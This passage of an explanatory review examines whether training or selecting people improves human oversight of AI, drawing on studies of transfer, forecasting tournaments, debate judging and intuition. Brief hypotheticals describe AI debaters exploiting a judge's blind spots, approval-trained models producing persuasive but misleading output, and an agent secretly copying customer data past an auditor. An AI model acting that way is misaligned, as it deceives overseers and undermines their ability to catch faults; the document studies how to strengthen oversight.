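The course made no difference on two other questions. In one, students had to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance, the closest of the four tasks to an overseer's job. Even on the rookie question, nearly two-thirds of students missed the statistical point after a term of teaching. The survey also had no comparison group of students taking a different course, so other coursework that term may account for some of the gain. The survey is still good evidence that people can use a classroom rule in an unrelated conversation, and it gives a realistic idea of how often they will.

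### What graduate school teaches

Lehman and colleagues studied much longer training. They tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of their first year, and retested some of them at the start of their third. The retest included 87 medical students, 77 law students, 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students.

In one question, a mayor defended his unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime had fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most damage this claim. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. Choosing it requires the idea of a comparison group, which psychologists learn in order to run experiments but which applies equally well to claims like the mayor's.

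Psychology students improved a great deal on questions about statistics and research methods. Medical students improved substantially, while law and chemistry students showed no significant change. All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, by similar amounts, so it is unlikely that the psychology students had become cleverer overall. A separate group of medical students took the test twice, six weeks apart, and showed no gain from having seen it before.

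A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles compared first-year students with third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, including clinical and developmental, the average score on these questions was 41% in the first year and 64% in the third. In chemistry it was 29% and 34%. Students in laboratory branches such as physiological psychology did no better in their third year than in their first. They had studied the same rules as students in the social branches, but Lehman and colleagues suspect that they had less practice applying them to everyday events. Only 17 students were in the laboratory branches, so this evidence is weak.

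The students chose their subjects rather than being assigned at random, so those in psychology may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. Retesting the same students accounts for differences in where they started, but not in how readily they learn. The test also used short multiple-choice questions, whereas an auditor has to find the weak point in a long document without a list of options.

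Some rules are much harder to teach than others. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and most people miss the 7. They find the same logic far easier when it concerns permission. An airport official checking that everyone entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera knows to look at those who are entering and those who are unvaccinated.

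In experiments by Patricia Cheng and colleagues, neither an intensive lesson nor a course in formal logic improved performance on such puzzles, but a brief lesson about obligations did. Law students at Michigan, who spend years studying permissions and obligations, also got better at the puzzles. Lehman and colleagues argue that the easiest rules to teach are those people have already partly worked out from daily life, such as how to judge what caused something. On this evidence, an employer would do better to teach overseers about comparison groups and sample sizes than to teach them formal logic.

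### Courses in critical thinking

Under Luis Alberto Machado, its Minister of State for the Development of Human Intelligence from 1979 to 1984, Venezuela started several programmes to make its population more intelligent. Harvard University and the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman designed one of them, Project Intelligence, which was later published in English as *Odyssey*. Its lessons taught schoolchildren to organise similarities and differences, continue sequences, analyse arguments and check whether statements are consistent. Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported in 1986 that the children improved on IQ tests and wrote better arguments.

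In a review of research on transfer, niplav (2024) estimates that courses of this kind, lasting a term or a year, raise scores on tests of general ability by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is far more than the 0.04 that Sala and colleagues found for cognitive training against active control groups. But IQ tests often include sequences to continue, and the children had practised something similar in their lessons. Their written arguments are better evidence that the lessons helped with more than test-taking, although the lessons had covered arguments too.

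niplav also has doubts about the trial because the researchers assigned whole classes to the programme instead of individual children. Classmates share a teacher and a neighbourhood, so their scores are not independent. Suppose 600 children sit in 20 classes of 30, and a fifth of the variance in scores lies between classes. The standard correction is 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8, and dividing 600 by 6.8 leaves the equivalent of about 88 children assigned one at a time. A trial can therefore look much larger than it is. The programme also had little other support at the time. Follman describes a 1986 review of thinking-skills programmes that had a single study of *Odyssey*, compared with 38 of a rival called Instrumental Enrichment.

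There is much more evidence on critical-thinking courses in general. Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 effects in 2015, all measured with standardised tests of critical thinking, and found an average effect of 0.30. An earlier analysis by the same group covered 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found an average effect of 0.34. Unlike the averages for brain training, its results varied about eleven times as much as chance would explain, so it makes sense to ask which courses work best. In the 2015 analysis, courses with discussion, realistic problems and mentoring did better.

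These tests mostly measure what the courses set out to teach. A student who practises evaluating arguments and then scores higher on a standard test of that skill has learned something useful, but the score doesn't show whether they would question an AI's medical report. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham concludes that people can learn strategies for the type of problem they practise, but that the evidence of transfer to new problems is less encouraging.

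Learning & the Brain's *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking*, a blog post for teachers, describes college students who had chosen a critical-thinking course and became better at spotting four reasoning errors that it covered. The blogger distrusts the effect sizes, some of which seem too large to be true. The test problems had much the same structure as the examples from class, so the blogger calls the result near transfer. Near transfer may be enough for an employer if the same four errors turn up in the AI outputs its staff review, but the employer would first have to find out which errors those outputs contain.

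### Games that train people out of a bias

Debiasing training aims to reduce one known error of judgement at a time. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single session with either a computer game or a video about biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. The game showed players where their own choices had been biased and let them practise. It reduced scores on tests of bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19% both times. The effects largely lasted, but the tests covered the same biases that the training had explained.

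Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested the game in a setting where nothing would remind people of it. Their 290 participants were graduate students on professional courses who all solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Because of the timetable, some students played the game before the case and others after it, and none knew that the case was a test of bias. Those who had already played were less likely to choose the option that confirmed the plan to go ahead.

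This result shows farther transfer than most of the others, because the subject and the setting were both new and nobody mentioned bias. Its main weaknesses are that students were assigned by timetable rather than at random, and that each made only one decision. An AI rater makes hundreds of small judgements a week, often when tired or bored. One good decision about a dramatic case is weak evidence that a single training session would still help a rater after hundreds of items.

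### Puzzle practice for AI safety researchers

Some people in AI safety have tried to train their own reasoning. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often can't quickly find out whether an idea is right. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (Raemon, 2023) proposes that they practise on problems with clear answers. Raemon, a software developer for the web forum LessWrong, began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little mathematics. Solvers work on a puzzle until they are 95% confident, check the answer and then ask how they could have reached it sooner. Over time, they look for exercises closer to their real work.

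The idea dates from 2021. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, Raemon recalls a colleague arguing that alignment researchers should prove they can think well in a field where mistakes show up, such as physics. Others thought spending months on a less important subject was a waste, so Raemon looked for a faster version. He imagined a camp where people would spend all day on physics puzzles and then do the same in two very different fields.

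Raemon also proposed a good test of whether the practice teaches something general. A large group would work through several unrelated kinds of problem over a few months, each person in a random order. If the practice does teach something general, people who meet a given kind of problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. This would measure performance on kinds of problem that participants had not yet practised, as a test of general skill must. He called the plan fairly expensive and said it was still too early to know whether the training worked.

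He then commissioned niplav's review, which took about 20 hours and covered 50 papers, ten of which niplav read in full. It concludes that far transfer is difficult to achieve. One of its better candidates is error management training, in which trainers encourage learners to make mistakes and think about them. A meta-analysis by Nina Keith and Michael Frese covered 2,183 people, many of them learning to use software, and found an advantage of 0.44 standard deviations over training that steers people away from mistakes. The advantage rose to 0.8 when people had to adapt what they had learned to a new task. But the advantage appeared only when learners could clearly see that they had made a mistake, and alignment researchers usually can't see their mistakes that clearly.

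A sceptic of Raemon's later workshops pointed out that puzzles in *Baba Is You*, a video game, may not resemble the planning problems people face in life. The sceptic would be persuaded if trainees solved problems of their own that they had long been stuck on. Another critic argued that tight feedback suits engineering, where people know what they are trying to build, but could harm a young science whose researchers are still working out what to aim for.

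Raemon responds to the first objection by saying that he doesn't expect training to make people better at everything. Someone who learns arithmetic does not become better at unrelated skills, but can use arithmetic wherever it is relevant. They need separate practice at noticing where it is relevant, because they may not realise that a problem is mathematical. The gumball experiments support him on this point, since participants differed far more in whether they thought of using statistics than in how well they used it.

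The evidence for his own programme is much weaker. After about six months of regular practice, he reported that he hardly ever felt stuck and that several times a day he caught himself working on the wrong part of a problem. He admits that it is easy to be deluded about the first. He had also spent years trying to get better at the video game *Downwell*, but said in the 2023 dialogue that he had not noticeably improved. Puzzle practice may well teach useful habits, but so far an employer would have only his own report to rely on.

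His point about noticing is more useful to overseers than the puzzles. The auditor who learned about samples from dice could practise on a mix of AI-written reports, some sound and some with samples too small to support their conclusions, without being told in advance which are which.

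## Are superforecasters a model for better judges of AI?

An employer could look for the few people who already judge well, instead of trying to make every overseer a little better with, for example, a lesson about sample sizes. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested this for debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. They hoped researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", as a forecasting project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

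### Why a debate might need a strong judge

Debaters in this scheme learn only to win, so training produces more of whatever persuades the judge, whether sound arguments or misleading statistics. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. On this model, debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails otherwise.

Majority voting, which they also discuss, behaves similarly. Suppose 25 people vote independently on which of two answers is right. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. If debate worked like this, a small improvement in judges close to the threshold would be very valuable, but the same improvement in much weaker judges would not be enough to make the scheme work.

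Irving and Askell describe the threshold as only an intuition. They say the region between clear failure and clear success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many. A person might be good enough to judge an argument about a lease but not one about encryption. They also didn't know whether people in general are above the threshold. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge.

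Irving and Askell tried a few such debates informally. In one, about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. They fixed this problem in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout, a rule change that didn't require a more able judge.

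### How the Good Judgment Project scored accuracy

The model for superjudges is the Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015, it competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

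The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, if it happens, and 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

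The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who always says 90% and is right 90% of the time averages 0.18. One who always says 90% but is right only 70% of the time averages 0.50, which is no better than saying 50% every time. Had that forecaster always said 70%, the average would have been 0.42.

Good forecasters need calibration, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They also need resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Suppose 5% of the code an auditor reviews is faulty, and she gives every file a 5% chance of being faulty. She is perfectly calibrated and has a low Brier score of 0.095, but she cannot tell a faulty file from a sound one. A low score can also mean that the questions were easy, so the project compared forecasters with others who had answered the same questions.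 An employer scoring its overseers would need to make the same comparison.

### What training and teamwork added

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 events. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to average several estimates, watch for common biases and start from a comparison class by checking how often similar events had happened before. An overseer could also start from a comparison class. If an AI agent succeeds on half of its tasks of a certain length, she should start with a 50% chance that it has failed the next one, however polished the result looks.

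The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, according to when in the life of a question people made their forecasts.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

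In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training lowered scores by 18%, and the two together lowered them by 28%. Teams shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning, and had some instruction in how to do this well.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years. The training never took more than an hour. Trained people's scores were 10 or 11% better in the first year, depending on the type of training, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three years. Dividing the differences by the spread between forecasters gives effect sizes of roughly 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. These are much larger than the 0.04 for far transfer from cognitive training, though the forecasters had learned rules for the same task the researchers tested them on.

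The comparison group received no training, so some of the gain could come from extra effort by the trained forecasters. They updated their forecasts more often in some years, but this explained only a small part of their advantage. They took the training at the start of a season and could look at it again during the next eight to ten months. The results are good evidence of a benefit lasting most of a year, but weaker evidence for the one to two years that Irving and Askell mention.

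Experience alone seems to have done little to improve accuracy. Untrained people who returned for another season were no more accurate than untrained newcomers, even though they had spent months making forecasts and seeing their scores. Some parts of the training seem to have mattered more than others. Forecasts were more accurate when people reported using comparison classes, while using the advice about politics, such as getting to know the main power players, had no clear link to accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, so they may have used comparison classes more often on easier questions.

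### What selection added

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 "superforecasters" in all, into five elite teams. In the middle two weeks of a question, their error scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, they did 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information.

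Selection explains only part of this. The superforecasters also had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project left none of its top performers working alone or in ordinary teams, so its results can't separate the benefit of choosing these people from the benefit of putting them together. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

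Still, the differences between people were not just luck. Slate Star Codex reports a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign that superforecasters slipped back towards the average in the second year, and Irving and Askell repeat this. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes some slippage, as the 70% figure implies. The elite teams may have raised their members' accuracy enough to hide this slippage.

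A correlation of 0.65 makes selection powerful. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected advantage of the people selected is:

expected advantage = correlation × average advantage on the selection test

The top 2% score an average of 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the selection test. Multiplying by 0.65 gives an expected advantage of about 1.6 standard deviations the next year, which would still put them ahead of about 94% of forecasters.

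The same formula applies if an employer selects people by intelligence tests instead of their record. In Chang and colleagues' data, a combined score on three tests of cognitive ability explained about 4 to 6% of the variance in accuracy, which implies a correlation of a little over 0.2.

| Selected by | Best half | Best 10% | Best 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy (correlation 0.65) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
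| Cognitive tests (correlation 0.22) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Keeping the more accurate half of a group of forecasters could therefore help about as much as the hour of training, and an employer could do both. The tests look weak partly because, as *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) notes, the volunteers were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The tests might be more useful in a more varied group of applicants. The 0.65 may be a little too high, because many people kept the same training and working arrangements from one year to the next.

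The failure of memory games is a reason to doubt that practice raises general ability, but selection works even if nobody can be made more intelligent, because people differ in ability and those differences last. The main drawback is the number of people an employer has to turn away. To hire 60 people from the top 2%, it would have to test 3,000, which is feasible for a small panel of debate judges but much harder for a company that needs thousands of raters.

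### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

Selection has a transfer problem too, because it works only if the people who do best on the test also do best at the job. Superforecasters have a good record on this within world politics, where Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. But their task was always to give the probability of an event by a certain date, with time to read the news and revise, which is different from deciding whether an AI's argument contains a hidden flaw.

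In a passage that niplav quotes, Tetlock and Gardner write that bridge players may become well calibrated about the tricks they will win, but that such judgement "transfers poorly, if at all, to another" context. They say that anyone hoping to become a better political forecaster by playing bridge should forget it. In 2024, niplav looked for research on whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects and found nothing that addressed the question directly.

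Tetlock was less severe in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. He said that calibration training transfers modestly, that calling the transfer zero is too extreme, and that it is probably greater when people understand what calibration is. He advised practising on judgements very similar to the ones that matter. For an AI auditor, that would mean estimating the probability that real pieces of AI-written code are faulty, rather than predicting elections.

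It may still be possible to select people for work in one subject by how well they perform in another. Good bridge players might tend to be good political forecasters because both activities draw on abilities they already had, even if practicing bridge does nothing for forecasting. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) says that accurate forecasters also tend to do well on other quantitative and logical problems. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether they also judge AI debates well by having the same people do both forecasting and judging.

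### Training people to know when they are right

Confidence matters in oversight because employers may use it to decide whose rating counts most, or which items need a second look. Metacognition is people's insight into their own thinking, including how well their confidence follows their accuracy. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) tried to improve it with practice in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*. Online volunteers repeatedly judged which of two images had brighter lines, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

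Over eight sessions, 29 people earned points for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. An active control group of 32 did the same task but earned points for handling harder images. The trained group's confidence ratings became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to a memory task on which they had received no feedback, though that task also involved choosing between two images and used the same confidence scale. On a stricter measure, which removes the effect of people's overall level of confidence, the evidence for transfer between the tasks was inconclusive.

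Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and found that the gain appeared abruptly at the start of training, with no clear improvement in later sessions. At that point, people began to earn rewards for rating their confidence well, and the meaning of the scale changed for the trained group. Before training, a rating of 1 meant very low confidence, which in a choice between two images suggests a guess with a 50% chance of being right. Once training began, the points system treated 1 as certainty of being wrong, 2 as a 33% chance of being right, 3 as 67% and 4 as certainty of being right.

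People could therefore raise their scores just by giving higher confidence ratings. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always gives a rating of 2 would average 0.64, where 1 is a perfect score. Always giving a 3 would raise the average to 0.81, though the person still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran simulations in which a general rise in confidence did not improve the stricter measure. Rouy and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that such a rise can improve it.

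They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a consistent scale. The results were about six times more likely if training had no effect than if it had one. The replication had only 18 people and reused the original study's control group. Rouy and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants may have reached a ceiling early, leaving little room to improve. The result is moderate evidence against this particular exercise, and the forecasting tournaments suggest that other kinds of training can reduce overconfidence. An employer could still learn from the study to explain exactly what each point on a confidence scale means before collecting ratings.

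Employers may also want to select for insight, the ability to tell when one's own answers are right. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that people with good insight on one kind of task tend to have it on others. It also found that a sizeable part of this ability is specific to each subject area, so employers would do best to test it on the work people will actually do.

### Choosing judges when nobody knows the answers

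The Good Judgment Project could identify its best forecasters because events settled every question. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the standard method as asking thousands of people at least 100 questions, waiting six to nine months to learn the outcomes, and keeping the top 2% of forecasters. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can settle this way. Irving and Askell point out that if developers had the right answers, they could train the model on them directly, without a debate.

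Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't. A company could choose judges by their results on debates about law and software, then test them on medicine. If their scores in medicine correlated with their earlier scores as strongly as forecasters' scores do from year to year, the top 2% would keep most of their advantage. If the correlation were only 0.1, their expected advantage would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would hardly justify the search.

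We could also score people by how closely they agree with everyone else. Atanasov and Himmelstein review several such methods, which don't require knowing the correct answers. They rank these methods second as a guide to forecasting skill, behind past accuracy and ahead of people's behaviour on the platform, psychological tests and expertise. Agreement works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out and leave the average close to the truth.

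Scoring raters against their group's average could work badly for judging AI. Suppose ten raters assess an agent's plan. Nine are persuaded by a misleading explanation and give the plan a 95% chance of being safe, while one notices the flaw and gives it 20%. The average is 87.5%. Measured against that average with the Brier formula, where lower is better, the nine each score 0.01 and the dissenter scores 0.91. If the plan is in fact unsafe, their scores against the actual outcome are 1.81 and 0.08. An employer who selected raters by agreement would keep the nine and dismiss the only one who had caught the problem. This is most likely to happen with models trained on human approval, since that training rewards whatever persuades most raters. An employer would therefore need to include some items with known answers, to check that the raters who agree with the average are also accurate.

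Even a judge with an excellent record can fail on the question that matters most. In the first year of the tournament, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. A fisherman then unexpectedly killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, equivalent to being 85% sure that nothing would happen, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. The tournament rewarded good averages, so one bad miss among a hundred questions did little harm, whereas an overseer who approves one catastrophic action may not get another chance.

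World events also don't adapt to the forecaster, whereas AI debaters learn from the judge's decisions. If a judge has a blind spot, the debaters will tend to find it during training. Irving and Askell want judges to face practised debaters, because a judge who sees through clumsy liars may still be fooled by skilled ones. But they add that however good the debaters in an experiment are, there might be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found. A company that selected judges by testing them against this year's models would have to retest them when the models became more persuasive.

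## Why does skill stay close to what was practised?

People who practise the n-back get better at it, and Tetlock and Gardner expect that playing bridge would not help someone forecast politics. The oldest explanation for such narrow learning is that practising one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, based this idea on a series of small experiments, including the one in which people judged the areas of rectangles.

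Thorndike and Woodworth had six people make many guesses at the areas of paper rectangles and check the true figure after each one. By the end, their average errors were about 4 square centimetres or less. The six then guessed the areas of triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar sizes, without being told the answers. Their average errors on these ranged from about 5 to 21 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than they had before training.

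One person did much better than the rest, cutting their error on the other shapes from 28 square centimetres to about 5. This person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, which worked for circles as well as rectangles. An element can therefore be an idea or a habit. The gumball lesson fits this account because the same rule about small samples applies to slot machines and colleges.

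In another experiment, closer to an overseer's work, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every word on printed pages that contained both e and s. They then tested the group on other pairs of letters and on misspelled words. Speed carried over better than accuracy, and accuracy improved most for pairs that shared a letter with the practised pair, such as s and p. In a similar exercise, one person marked English verbs for about four hours and cut their errors from 22 to 11, but their errors on other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50.

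Thorndike and Woodworth warn against relying on any single record, because some pages were harder than others. Eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no training in between, also got faster and missed 78 words the second time, compared with 58 the first. Still, an employer should be wary when a trained reviewer works faster, because the reviewer may not be any better at detecting faults.

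### Patterns stored in memory

Research on chess suggests that years of practice improve memory mainly for positions like those in real games. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed around 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse on these boards than the beginner had done on real positions.

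The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind, but that a master's items are larger. A master remembers a king, a rook and three pawns as one familiar arrangement, or "chunk", while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Sala and Gobet say that chess experts know tens of thousands of chunks, and that this knowledge is too specific to be much use in other fields. This would explain why chess lessons do so little for children's reasoning.

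Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later work corrected part of their result. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards. The strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, recalled about five more pieces from a real position but only one more from a random board. Gobet and Simon think strong players know so many patterns that a few appear on random boards by chance.

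Researchers have found the same basic pattern in bridge, electronics and computer programming. An experienced database engineer probably reads an 80-line script as a handful of familiar operations, which should help her with code similar to what she has read for years. If an AI agent writes in an unusual style, or makes mistakes that human programmers never make, her experience may help her less, as a chess master's does with a scrambled board.

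### Failing to notice that a known solution applies

Chunks explain why experts do well on familiar material, but people also fail to use things they know. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour along with the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions.

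Before they saw the puzzle, students memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory experiment. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. He splits his army and sends each group down a different road, so that they all arrive together.

Twelve students then heard that one of the stories might help with the puzzle, and 11 of them solved it. Only three of the 15 who got no hint did, compared with 8% of students in another of the experiments who had read no story. The students who got no hint remembered the fortress story just as well as those who did, but 12 of the 15 said they hadn't thought to use any of the stories.

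Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, studied what makes people notice the connection. Two problems have surface similarity when they share details that don't affect the solution, such as being about soldiers or rays, and structural similarity when they share the features that determine which solutions will work. Their students read a story about repairing the filament of a sealed lightbulb with several weak beams, and later tried the tumour puzzle.

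The story had four versions. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound. The reason for using weak beams was either that a strong one would break the glass, much as a strong ray would harm healthy tissue, or that no machine could produce a strong one.

| Version of the story | Solved the puzzle without a hint | Solved it in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
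| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, no strong beam available | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, no strong beam available | 13% | 47% |

Changing lasers to ultrasound made people much less likely to solve the puzzle without a hint, although the same solution works for both. After a hint, this change had no noticeable effect, but changing the reason for using weak beams still mattered. Both surface and structural similarity seem to help people think of an earlier case, but only structural similarity helps them use it. Each group had about 15 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

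When two problems do look alike, people can make the connection days later and in a different place. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh gave the lightbulb problem to 21 students who had studied the tumour puzzle in their psychology course three to seven days before. Of these, 81% solved it without being told that the two were related, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks didn't include the puzzle.

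Experts are better at recognising when problems in their own field share an underlying principle. In 1981, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics undergraduates and PhD students to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as slopes or springs, while the PhD students grouped them by the law needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. Holyoak and Koh infer that experts should also be better at using analogies from other fields, though their experiments did not test this.

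### From a reasoning course to a database

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, argued that researchers disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed nine dimensions along which learning and later use can differ. Three concern the skill and how researchers test it, and six concern the setting.

Suppose a woman who took a course in statistical reasoning a year ago now has to audit a database migration. An AI agent has moved two million customer records to a new system, and it reports that it checked 1,000 of them and found no errors. But it checked the 1,000 oldest records, and the migration corrupted the 1% of records that use a newer date format. Her course covered this kind of mistake with the example of an opinion poll that reached only people with landlines.

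| Dimension | Reasoning course | Database audit |
|---|---|---|
| Type of skill | A general principle about samples | The same principle, plus ways to query a database |
| Measure of performance | Correct answers to exercises | Faults caught before a deadline |
| Demand on memory | The chapter title says which rule to use | She has to recall the rule and see that it applies |
| Subject | Polls, dice and medical trials | Customer records |
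| Place | A classroom | An office |
| Time | The same day | A year later |
| Purpose | Passing the course | Approving or stopping a real change |
| Social setting | Working alone | Colleagues waiting for her approval |
| Form | Short written questions | Code, logs and a long summary by the agent |

If she thinks of the poll, she can easily work out that a random sample of 300 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one corrupted record. The agent's much larger sample had no chance of including one, but to realise this, she has to know, or think to ask, which records the agent checked and how they differ from the rest. That will be much easier for someone who knows the database than for someone who has only taken the course.

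Barnett and Ceci give no formula for combining the dimensions into one distance, so an employer can't use the table to predict how likely she is to catch the fault, but can use it to plan a course. The employer could easily replace the polls with old migrations, use summaries in the agent's own format and repeat the training every few months. The demand on memory is harder to remove, because the auditor will always have to work out for herself which rule a new case needs.

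### When to trust an auditor's intuition

An experienced auditor may simply feel that something is wrong, without applying a rule. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting such feelings. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues.

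Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters work in environments too irregular for this kind of skill to develop. They may feel just as sure as the nurses do, so Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as evidence that an intuition is right.

Most oversight jobs lack at least one of the conditions:

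- A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually never finds out which was right, and the cues can change with each new model.
- The judge of an AI debate faces debaters who learn to produce whatever cues the judge relies on.
- A radiologist has a fairly regular environment, because anatomy hardly changes. But she may hear about a bleed that she and the AI tool both missed only if the patient gets worse, and perhaps not even then.
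- An auditor of AI agents soon finds out if a migration crashes. If she approves code that secretly copies customer data, she may never hear about it, and she will probably count that review as a success.

Kahneman and Klein add that people are often expert in one part of their job but not another. Financial auditors who are good with hard data, such as unpaid invoices, may be much worse at recognising signs of fraud. An auditor of AI agents could similarly have good intuitions about code that will crash but poor ones about sabotage. Her employer could supply the missing feedback by planting faults in the work she reviews and then revealing them, as long as the planted faults resemble those that agents produce.

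### What makes skills carry further

Comparing similar examples can partly overcome the failure to notice a connection. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe it as the best-established way to help people apply a principle to a new case. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) had students read two stories with the same solution and describe what the stories had in common. One was about the general, the other about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having many people throw buckets of water at once.

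In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that 47% of students who compared the two stories solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, against 16% of those who read both stories without comparing them. The benefit of comparing disappeared in a second experiment, where students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before the puzzle. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories then solved it without a hint, about the same as people who have read no story. Waiting a week made little further difference, so Catrambone and Holyoak conclude that the change of setting did more harm than the passage of time. Most students in the half-hour group could still solve the puzzle once they got a hint.

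They then tried a stronger lesson. Students studied three examples, and detailed questions directed them to the goal, the obstacle and the method in each. The puzzle's wording also changed slightly to mention that the rays had to reach the tumour "all at once". A week later, 74% of the 23 students solved it without a hint. The experiment can't separate the effect of the third example from that of the detailed questions.

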